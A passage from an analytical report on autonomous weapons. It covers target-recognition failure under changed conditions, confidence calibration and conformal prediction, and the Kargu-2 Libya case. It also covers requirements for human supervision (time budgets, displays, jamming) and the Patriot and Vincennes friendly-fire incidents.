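Average error rates are especially misleading when an enemy can influence the conditions. In an invented example, a recogniser misses 2 per cent of launchers in nine conditions out of ten and 60 per cent in the tenth. If all ten are equally common, it misses 7.8 per cent overall (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60), and the test report may give only that number. Once the enemy discovers the tenth condition and reproduces it whenever possible, the relevant miss rate is 60 per cent. Inspectors should therefore ask for results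 under each condition and pay most attention to the worst one that an enemy could bring about.

Missed targets are mainly a military problem, but the usual response to them endangers civilians. When the weapon starts failing to recognise launchers under covers, its users will want to loosen the target profile or lower the confidence threshold. Either change would also make the weapon identify covered civilian lorries as targets.

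Developers can collect new images and retrain the software, but each retrained version needs new tests. If the enemy changes its methods every two weeks and an update takes five weeks, the weapon is always out of date. Developers also learn slowly from failures, because a loitering weapon that dives onto a decoy destroys itself, and its crew may record the strike as a hit.

### What Ukraine shows about the last stretch

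Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He considered it effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His figure is an estimate, not based on a count, but he sells these drones and has little reason to understate their performance.

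Matviyuk's company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that the outlet interviewed leave the decision to strike to a human operator. Many of their drones guide themselves only in the last stretch of the flight. The operator picks a target on the video, and the software guides the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that self-guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

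The two sets of figures are compatible because they concern different tasks. Software that follows a chosen vehicle compares each video frame with one from a fraction of a second earlier, when the light, angle and camouflage were almost the same. Software that finds a vehicle relies on training images that may be months old and from another region, so the difference in conditions is far larger. A high success rate in the last stretch of flight is therefore poor evidence that the same drone could choose its own targets, and a buyer should ask which task a quoted hit rate measures.

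Even simple tracking can fail when smoke hides the target or another vehicle crosses in front of it. The software may then follow the wrong vehicle, and if the communications link to the operator is lost, nobody can correct it.

### Why a confident error passes the threshold

A recogniser's confidence in a label depends on how well the other labels fit, though it is easily misread as a measure of how much the object resembles the target. In the usual design, the network gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the only labels are "launcher" and "lorry", the confidence that an object is a launcher is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the launcher's raw score minus the lorry's.

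Suppose a fuel tanker drives past, and the training images contained no tankers. Its long cylinder gives a raw score of 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "lorry", so d is 3 and the confidence is 0.953. This exceeds the threshold of 0.95 in the earlier example, so the weapon may fire. The confidence is this high because the formula compares only "launcher" and "lorry", with no label for "neither". Adding a third label for everything else helps, but only with objects that resemble something in the training data.

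Unfamiliar images can even raise a network's confidence. If a new sensor produces harsher contrast and doubles both raw scores, the difference between them, d, rises from 3 to 6 and the confidence rises to 0.998, although the image contains no new evidence about the vehicle. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that common types of network can assign almost complete confidence to inputs very far from their training data.

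Raising the confidence threshold does not reliably screen out errors. Suppose, to simplify Simpson's trial, that the program assigns 90 per cent confidence to its answer for each of 100 objects and gets 25 right. A threshold of 85 per cent would accept all 100 answers, including the 75 errors, while a threshold of 95 per cent would reject them all, including the 25 correct ones. A threshold works only if correct answers tend to score higher than errors, and that tendency may disappear in new conditions.

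### Remedies and where they stop

**Broader training data.** The most direct remedy is to train on more seasons, places, angles and sensors. This works for conditions that developers can foresee and photograph, but not for tactics an enemy has yet to use. Defense One reported that developers increasingly use artificial images where photographs are scarce, though a network may then learn quirks of the rendering software. Developers also tend to collect images of targets, but the danger to civilians depends at least as much on how the network handles non-targets such as tractors, buses and tankers.

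**Calibrated confidence.** A recogniser is calibrated if, when its confidence is 90 per cent, it is right about 90 per cent of the time. Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University showed in 2017 that many modern networks were overconfident, and that dividing all the raw scores by one constant corrected most of the overconfidence. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images that were kept out of the network's training. If the constant is 3, the difference of 3 between the tanker's raw scores becomes 1, the recogniser's confidence drops from 0.953 to 0.73, and the weapon does not fire.

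The constant suits the conditions in which engineers measured it. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested calibration methods on increasingly distorted images and found that good calibration on familiar images did not carry over reliably to distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, but its calibration also worsened with distortion. Calibration also leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so the system still rates the tanker as more likely to be a launcher than a lorry, and only the threshold prevents an attack on it.

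Engineers can add a separate check that tests whether an image resembles the training data. One method measures how far the network's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images, and rejects the image if it is further away than 99 per cent of familiar images. If the weapon is programmed to hold fire by default, this check can stop attacks in conditions that nobody anticipated.

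A check that stops the weapon from attacking when an image is unfamiliar can block nearly every attack. If dust makes 60 per cent of a day's images unfamiliar, the weapon will refuse most of its chances to attack, and the crew will press for a looser setting. The check also misses some unfamiliar objects. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image is rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than those photographs. A civilian vehicle that looks exactly like the army's version is even harder to detect, because its image is familiar.

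Developers have to choose the images they use to test the check for unfamiliar objects. If the check rejects pictures of cats, that is little evidence that it would reject an unfamiliar fuel tanker. An inspector can ask which unfamiliar examples the developers used, how many the check missed, and whether anyone has loosened its setting since the test.

**Conformal prediction.** This method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of possible labels instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set includes the correct label. For a guarantee of 99 per cent, it works as follows:

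1. Engineers take 999 labelled images that played no part in training. For each, they calculate 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label, so that a bad answer gets a high number.
2. They sort these numbers and take the 990th smallest as the cut-off, because 990 is 99 per cent of 999 + 1. Suppose that it is 0.80.
3. For each new image, the software keeps every label whose number is at most 0.80, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.20.
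4. The weapon may attack only if "launcher" is the only label left.

An image with a confidence of 0.75 for "launcher" and 0.25 for "lorry" keeps both labels, so the weapon holds fire. The guarantee applies no matter how poor the network is, because a poor network produces larger sets of labels. It requires only that the new image come from the same mixture of conditions as the 999 images.

Suppose that lorries in dust made up 2 per cent of that mixture, and that the method failed on half of them and on nothing else. The overall error is then 1 per cent, as guaranteed. If half of the vehicles in combat are lorries in dust, the error rises to 25 per cent, and the software's output will not show that the guarantee no longer holds.

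Even when combat conditions match those in testing, it is easy to read too much into the guarantee. It covers the share of images with errors, but a commander needs to know the share of attacks that would hit the wrong target. If the weapon examines 10,000 vehicles and 50 are launchers, an error rate of 1 per cent allows 100 errors. If nearly all of those errors are lorries given the single label "launcher", the weapon would attack about 100 lorries and at most 50 launchers.

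Statisticians have extended the method to changing conditions. One version gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions, but this requires knowing how the conditions differ. Another adjusts the cut-off as errors come to light, which works well when outcomes are known quickly, as in weather forecasting. The users of a weapon may not learn what it hit until weeks later, if at all.

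All these remedies work better with fresh local data. Before approving use in a new area, a service can collect and label a few hundred images there with the same sensor, including many of civilian vehicles, and compare the system's results on them with the test record. This costs little and quickly reveals large shifts, but not rare errors, and the sample becomes less representative as soon as the enemy moves.

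### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya

The case most often cited as an autonomous weapon's first attack on humans provides no evidence about target recognition. It involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. In a 548-page report on the civil war, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" without a data connection to an operator.

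The word "or" makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the panel did not state that any of them attacked without a link to an operator. Nor did it report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The "significant casualties" in the panel's next paragraph refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. An article from The Verge applied the phrase to the retreating forces, although the rest of the article was meant to correct exaggerated reports. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the article as teaching material.

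The date of the fighting is also uncertain. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), an NPR story, placed it in March 2020, as many others did. The panel wrote that an offensive began on 27 March and that the attacks followed. It listed 27 May as the date it identified the delivery of the Kargu-2 to Libya.

Headlines claimed more than the UN panel had reported. DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* presented a death as fact. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the UN experts implied some probably had. The NPR headline said a drone "with a mind of its own" had been used in combat, while the article acknowledged that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths.

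Turkish officials denied the claim. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), unnamed military sources said that the drones flew to the area by themselves and that operators then decided on each strike. İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied autonomous attacks but said that adding the capability was technically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. These sources had an obvious interest in the answer, and the manufacturer's statements do not settle it either. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) found that before the UN report the company had advertised autonomous and manual modes and a drone that could "autonomously fire-and-forget". Afterwards, the company described autonomy as a matter of navigation only, with an operator in charge of every strike.

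An autonomous attack is therefore possible but unproven. Observers on the ground could not have told whether the drone was attacking autonomously because, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. Investigators would need the drone's log or a record of its radio link. Even proof of an autonomous attack would not show how often the drone recognised its targets correctly.

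Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over a first death missed the point. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Nasu asked whether such a drone could tell a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his land, or detect that a retreating soldier was wounded and could no longer fight. Someone unconscious or with internal injuries might show no sign visible to a camera. Nasu proposed confining the drone to places where civilians are unlikely to be, but that does not protect the wounded soldier.

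### Comparing weapons with soldiers

Human soldiers can also misidentify something familiar when it appears in an unfamiliar form. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq saw two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like the Soviet-built Hind.

Outdated information misleads people as well. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported that the site had once belonged to the naval base next door, and that sources briefed on preliminary findings blamed old intelligence that did not show the school. A Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge thought the missile had flown to the coordinates it was given. If so, the failure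 lay with the people who kept the data rather than with any target-recognition software.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue, as Arkin did, that a machine need not be perfect. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, set out their argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. They say a machine should be judged against the people who would otherwise make the decision, whose conduct "is not always a very high standard". In the Maven figures, human analysts did better, identifying objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather, but the data include no human figure for bad weather, so they do not show whether people or Maven cope better when conditions change.

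A fair comparison would give software and people the same scenes, including dust, damage and deception, with the sensors and time each would have in combat. It would count false matches separately from missed targets, because overall accuracy combines the two. If 10 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers and the rest are lorries, software that labels every vehicle a lorry is 99 per cent accurate but misses every launcher. The comparison would also allow people to look again, ask a colleague or decline to fire, as they do in practice.

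The number of errors also depends on how many decisions are made. A soldier who examines 50 civilian vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of them for targets makes one error on average, while a weapon with half that error rate that examines 500 makes five. An enemy who finds a recogniser's weakness can also use it against every copy, whereas soldiers differ, so what fools one may not fool another.

The right human baseline depends on what the weapon would replace. The National Academies noted that users will judge AI-enabled capabilities against how a system performed before it had AI. For a drone that already has a pilot watching the video, the baseline is the pilot's record with the same camera, not the record of a frightened rifleman at a checkpoint. A weapon that outperforms its operators in one war may do worse than them in the next, so testers would have to repeat the comparison whenever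 the software, the enemy or the theatre changed.

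## What a human supervisor needs in order to intervene

Testing misses some errors and combat introduces others, so armed forces usually have a person supervise an autonomous weapon while it operates. According to the ICRC, that person can intervene effectively only with continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a mechanism for acting, such as a permanent communication link or a physical switch. A supervisor with clear video and two minutes to think still cannot stop a strike without a working link.

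### Turning the conditions into requirements

To intervene, a supervisor needs to be aware of what is happening and what the weapon is about to do. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study, describes three levels of awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor watching a video feed may see a lorry without realising that the weapon has classified it as a missile launcher, or may realise this without knowing that the weapon will dive in 40 seconds. Evaluators can measure awareness with a method that the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the 1980s. They pause a simulated mission without warning, blank the screens, and ask the supervisor what the weapon is tracking and what it will do next. Then they compare the answers with the simulation's record.

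Supervisors also have to foresee how the weapon will function, or they cannot judge when to step in. The ICRC points out that this requires a predictable environment, so tightly limiting the conditions in which the weapon operates also makes the supervisor's job easier.

To check the condition on time, evaluators need to measure how long a person takes to respond and how much time passes between the first alert and the last moment at which the weapon can still break off its attack. If the response takes longer than the time available, the supervisor has no real control. The ICRC notes that supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

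The means of stopping the weapon can fail even when the supervisor acts in time. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 commentary, notes that a software "kill switch" works only while the link functions and the weapon still responds to commands. After American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the operators could disable the equipment before it hit anything else because they had physical access to it. A supervisor 100 kilometres from a drone cannot do this. A stop command that passes through faulty targeting software may fail along with it, so evaluators should check whether the cut-off has its own receiver and circuit.

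The specification has to define a safe state for the weapon to enter when the supervisor stops it, and how the weapon reaches that state. The ICRC warns that interrupting a machine at once can be more dangerous than waiting, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a self-driving car that halts on a busy motorway may cause a crash. A drone that cuts its motor will fall with its warhead onto whatever is below. It also helps if the supervisor can reject a single target without ending the mission, because someone whose only control is a full abort may hesitate to use it over one doubtful lorry.

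### Four kinds of supervision

Supervision can mean several different jobs:

| What the person does | If the person does nothing | What the person can know before a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | The weapon holds fire | The object, place and time |
| Vetoes within a time limit | The weapon attacks | The object, place and time, after assessing the alert |
| Watches and can stop the weapon | The weapon keeps attacking | The general situation, but not always the next target |
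| Launches and can recall the weapon | The mission continues | The type of target and the area |

Requiring a person's approval removes the uncertainty about which object the weapon will attack, when and where, but the person can still misjudge what is on the screen.

The supervisor may have the same screen for approvals and vetoes, but after a missed alert, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one subject only to a veto attacks. Suppose a weapon raises 100 alerts, 90 for real targets and 10 for false matches, and the supervisor judges every alert correctly but answers one in ten too late. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section's examples.) If the weapon needs approval, it misses nine real targets on average and attacks nothing by mistake. If the supervisor has only a veto, the weapon attacks all 90 real targets and, on average, one wrong object, because a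 veto removes uncertainty only about the attacks that the supervisor assesses in time.

A supervisor who watches a weapon and can halt it does little to prevent the first mistaken attack, but is mainly useful for preventing more. If the weapon strikes every 20 seconds and its crew need 50 seconds after the first strike to notice the mistake and halt it, it will have made three strikes. A programmed cap of two strikes would have prevented the third.

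The ability to recall a weapon lets a supervisor act on information that arrives after launch. In the earlier example, shelling drove villagers onto a road after the survey but before the mission. A supervisor who learns this during the flight can call the weapon back. Recall doesn't help when the weapon finds and attacks a lorry within a minute.

American policy leaves room for all four arrangements. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, contrary to common belief. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version exempts some weapons from senior review if they defend unmanned vehicles, have an operator supervising them, and target equipment, not people. When supervision helps a weapon qualify for lighter review, it is especially important to check that the supervisor could stop the weapon.

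### A time budget

Suppose a loitering weapon detects an object 4 kilometres away and closes on it at 50 metres per second. It will arrive in 4,000/50 = 80 seconds. The supervisor needs 8 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to assess the object and 8 to decide. Sending the command takes 2 seconds, and the weapon needs another 5 to abandon the attack. The total is 38 seconds, which leaves a comfortable margin of 42 seconds if there is only one alert.

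If one or more weapons raise three alerts at once and a single supervisor finishes each response before starting the next, the responses are complete after 38, 76 and 114 seconds, and the third is 34 seconds too late. If the supervisor instead turns to the next alert as soon as they have made a decision, while the previous command is still on its way, each alert occupies them for 31 seconds. The responses are then complete after 38, 69 and 100 seconds, so the third is still 20 seconds too late.

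The supervisor has less than 80 seconds if the weapon cannot break off its final dive. If the dive starts 500 metres from the object, the stop has to take effect within 70 seconds. The supervisor can then no longer handle two alerts one after the other in time, but can still handle both with the overlapping method, with one second to spare. A buyer who calculates the available time by dividing the detection distance by the weapon's speed will overestimate how many alerts one person can manage.

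The sum also gives the minimum distance from the object at which the weapon has to alert its supervisor. The weapon covers 38 × 50 = 1,900 metres while the supervisor responds, and the dive adds 500 metres, so the minimum is 2,400 metres. The launcher-hunting weapon in the section on testing recognised its target at about 1,000 metres, which leaves only 20 seconds before impact, too little time for anyone to veto the attack.

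Designers can sometimes give supervisors the time they lack. The ICRC suggests safeguards that guarantee an alert and enough time for a human response before any attack begins. A loitering weapon could circle at a distance until the supervisor has had time to look. The delay uses fuel, and the target may move or shoot the weapon down, but these drawbacks are reasonable when the weapon is searching near civilian traffic. The software can also limit open alerts to the number one person can handle and hold fire on any other targets.

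Delaying a response does not help against an incoming missile. One approaching a ship at 700 metres per second from 10 kilometres away arrives in about 14 seconds, but noticing and assessing alone take 23 seconds in the budget above. The crew would have to detect the missile almost 27 kilometres away to complete one response, so they could not veto the engagement in time. According to Puscas, Patriot operators in 2003 had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution, with displays that were confusing and at times wrong. They could press a button in that time, but could hardly discover that a display was wrong.

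With weapons this fast, people make the most important decisions before the attack, when they set the operating envelope. During the attack, they can still stop the gun after a first mistake.

### What the display must show

Puscas argues that an interface should let the supervisor monitor the weapon's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). The screen should therefore show what the weapon detects, its confidence level and what it will do next. Under the ICRC's condition on time, the screen should also show how long the supervisor has left to stop the weapon.

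To see what the weapon has detected, a supervisor needs the sensor image as well as the software's label. If the software mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher and the screen shows only a launcher symbol on a map, the supervisor has no evidence to check the label against. The image gives them a chance to notice the fuel tank. The supervisor may also want to look from another angle. Puscas cites research in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the steering to the software, which suggests that supervisors would use a camera control if they had one.

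How information is displayed matters as much as whether it is available. Puscas attributes the USS Vincennes's misidentification of Iran Air Flight 655 partly to an overly complex display, which gave the crew the impression that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing. Because the system displayed altitude as a number, an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which an arrow would have shown at a glance.

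Uncertainty is harder to display well. Puscas cites studies in which people performed better, and took over from the machine more successfully, when the system gave them information about its uncertainty. But Puscas criticises proposals to display a bare figure, such as an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. Such a figure doesn't show whether 87 per cent is enough to justify an attack, or what else the object might be. It may also be wrong, as in the Air Force trial of 2021. A specific doubt, such as "launcher or fuel tanker, rear of vehicle hidden", is more useful to a supervisor because it suggests what to look for.

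The supervisor has to know which mode the weapon is in to know what it will do next. Puscas reports that drivers of partly automated cars crash when they believe the car is more automated than it is at that moment. With a weapon, the dangerous mistake is believing it is less automated than it is. A supervisor who thinks the weapon is waiting for approval, when it is in veto mode, will do nothing about a doubtful target and expect the weapon not to fire. Each mode should therefore have a distinct alert, and the screen should state what will happen if nobody responds.

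The countdown should run to the last moment at which a stop command can work, so that supervisors can see it coming. The chair of the UN expert group noted in a 2021 summary, which Puscas reproduces, that there might always be a point after which nobody can intervene. In the time budget, the weapon begins its dive after 70 seconds and reaches the object after 80. Sending the command and breaking off take 7 seconds and must be finished before the dive, so the supervisor has to press the button within 63 seconds. A countdown to impact would overstate the time left to intervene by 17 seconds.

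The supervisor has only a few seconds to take in all this information. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, but Puscas warns against taking this as a demand for simplicity, since a plain screen can hide a weapon's complexity without reducing it. Explanations of how the software reached its answer may also increase the workload in combat. If one takes 10 seconds to read, the time needed for each alert rises from 38 seconds to 48, and the supervisor can no longer handle two at once, even with overlapping responses. Detailed explanations are more useful after the mission, when crews can study them to learn where the weapon makes mistakes.

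### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming covers a radio signal with noise at the receiver. A jammer near the target is usually much closer to the weapon than to the supervisor, so it may block the supervisor's commands while the weapon's video still arrives. A supervisor watching clear video may not realize that a stop command won't get through, so the display should show when the weapon last acknowledged a signal from the supervisor.

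Loss of the communications link between a weapon and its supervisor is foreseeable. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons, along with human error and coding mistakes. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the weapon will stop, return or continue if it loses the link.

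A weapon that loses contact with its supervisor can be programmed to stop, which means that it abandons its mission and lands, disarms or destroys itself. This is the most predictable option, because the weapon cannot attack once it detects the loss of contact. It is also the easiest for an enemy to exploit, since anyone with a strong enough jammer can defeat the weapon. Where the weapon comes down matters too, because the enemy may capture a drone that lands intact.

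A weapon that returns to base can fly again, but it has to navigate there. Jamming often affects satellite navigation as well as the radio link, so the weapon may drift off course. It also has to keep fuel in reserve. If the flight back takes 8 minutes, a weapon with 30 minutes of fuel can search for only 22 minutes, even when nobody jams it.

A weapon that continues after its link fails keeps most of its military value, but it can continue in two very different ways. It may complete an attack on an object that a person chose before the link failed. It could then still follow the wrong object, or the situation could have changed since the choice, for example if a bus has pulled up alongside. Or the weapon may go on searching and attack whatever matches its profile, with no one able to veto the attack. The Department of Defense made this distinction in the version of its directive that preceded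 the 2023 revision. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it was not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

When a weapon is searching an area with any civilian traffic, the most defensible default is to hold fire and return. A warship's crew are on board with its gun, so they can use a physical switch to stop it. An underwater weapon may have no usable link for most of its mission, so its users should assess it as an unsupervised weapon from the start.

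An ordinary stop command works only if the link is working at the moment of danger. Engineers can instead make the weapon hold fire by default, much as a train brakes when the driver releases the dead man's handle. The supervisor's station sends a short signal every second, and the weapon may attack only while the signals keep arriving, so jamming has the same effect as a stop command. But the weapon also holds fire when hills or bad weather interrupt the radio. To avoid this, designers may let it tolerate a gap of, say, 10 seconds. At 50 metres per second, it then flies 500 metres before it treats the link as lost, and if jamming starts 5 seconds before the dive, the attack goes ahead. Requiring a fresh signal just before the weapon commits to the dive removes most of this risk.

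### Why jamming leads armies towards autonomy

Armies at war are reluctant to accept a weapon that turns back whenever someone jams it. In May 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and reported that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front. A drone that a pilot steers by video is most likely to lose its link near the target, because many of the jammers are on or beside the vehicles and positions it attacks. Self-guidance in the last stretch of the flight solves this problem, and it appeals to armies because of the several-fold rise in successful strikes that Bondar reported.

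A person still chooses the target if a drone's operator can pick it on the video feed before jamming cuts the link. But if jamming covers the whole approach, the operator cannot do this, and the obvious technical answer is to let the software choose. The same jamming then prevents the operator from supervising the software. A supplier may claim that a weapon can find its own targets under heavy jamming and that its operator can stop it at any time. Both claims can be true only if the stop command travels by a route the jamming does not reach.

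Since 2024, Russian and Ukrainian forces have flown drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries video and commands without radio. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. Still, its wide use shows that armies can respond to jamming by protecting the link between operator and drone, as well as by using drones that can operate without one.

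In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control through a continuous link is too fragile for war. They propose that commanders delegate to machines as they do to junior officers, by stating the purpose and limits of a mission and leaving the execution to them. This would keep weapons useful under jamming, but everything would depend on decisions made before launch, since nobody could correct the weapon afterwards. The comparison with junior officers is weak here, because an officer who loses contact and finds a village full of refugees can see that the order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues' own table of the principles behind this style of command shows that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding and the commander's intent apply only in part. Such delegation is reasonable when the operating envelope is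 tight enough to be acceptable without a supervisor.

### Checking that supervision works

Evaluators should test the stop command while someone jams the link, and measure the time from when the supervisor presses the button to when the weapon can no longer attack. They have to confirm at the weapon itself that it can no longer attack, because a console message that the command "has gone out" doesn't show this. The trials should include jamming in one direction only, faults in the targeting software, and stop commands sent at the last moment the manufacturer claims they will work. By the rule for test records with no failures, 59 successful stops in a row support only the claim that fewer than 5 per cent will fail.

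In tests, alerts should arrive as often and as irregularly as they will in use. Suppose that a supervisor receives 30 alerts an hour and spends 31 seconds on each. The work fills only 26 per cent of the hour, but alerts that arrive at random will sometimes bunch together. The chance that at least two more will follow any given alert within 30 seconds is about 2.6 per cent, and under the time budget above, the supervisor would deal with the third too late. This would happen nearly once an hour on average, and more often if lorries travel in convoys. Swarms make the problem much worse, and a test that spaces the alerts evenly, two minutes apart, would never reveal it.

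Testers should measure response times with ordinary crews and report the slowest times as well as the average. If the average is 38 seconds but one response in 20 takes more than 70, the crew will be too late to veto one false match in 20, even when alerts come one at a time. Training strongly affects response times. Puscas cites John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The trials should also be long enough for crews to get bored, because people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop paying attention and to trust them too much.

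## How well human supervision works

A supervisor with a clear display, enough time and a working stop button can still allow or order a wrong attack. In 1988, the crew of an American Navy Aegis air-defence system shot down an airliner, and in 2003, crews of the American Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly fighters. Investigators examined these cases closely, and psychologists have measured in experiments how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

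### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that an operator must authorise each attack in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The designers adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army's 1984 guidance was to leave automatic mode off. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

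On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Crews had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover many types of anti-radiation missile, and the descending jet met them too. The crew saw the symbol of a missile heading towards them and got no reply from the aircraft's identification transponder, which had probably lost power. They could not check their radar picture against anyone else's because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the aircraft's path would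 have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

Accounts differ on which mode Patriot was in during the shootdowns. Hawley traces them to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human in the loop confirmed the attack on a misidentified object.

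After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They had crews put the launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot. Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

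Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

### What investigators concluded and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements clearly succeeded and one probably did. The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The identification transponders performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and training had taught its crews to trust the software. This way of operating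 suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. Ordinary trials can't measure a rate that low. By the rule of 3/n from the section on testing, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without an error to show that the rate was lower than that. Trials could still show that this kind of mistake was possible. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident, but the Army did not act on either.

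Hawley had also warned the Army himself, in a paper he drafted in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. In the meantime, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. But it also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

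After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. No more ballistic missiles came either, which was lucky because, as Hawley points out, they often arrive too fast for crews to get outside approval. The Army later added checks on engagement decisions, included similar incidents in its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. As of 2017, however, courses were not much longer, soldiers still changed jobs before they had mastered this one, and the same kinds of mistake still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

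### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark, another American warship, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

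The ship's Aegis system had largely correct data. It recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But a crew member reported a military code, which the Navy's investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft at the airport. Others then announced that the aircraft was descending. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain gave the order to fire.

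Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that the Vincennes crew failed to recognise the correct data it displayed. This slightly understates the system's part in the error, because the display made it hard to see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. The crew's mistake in 1988 was nearly the reverse of the Patriot crew's in 2003, when it accepted a wrong classification of the Tornado. Advising crews to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner.

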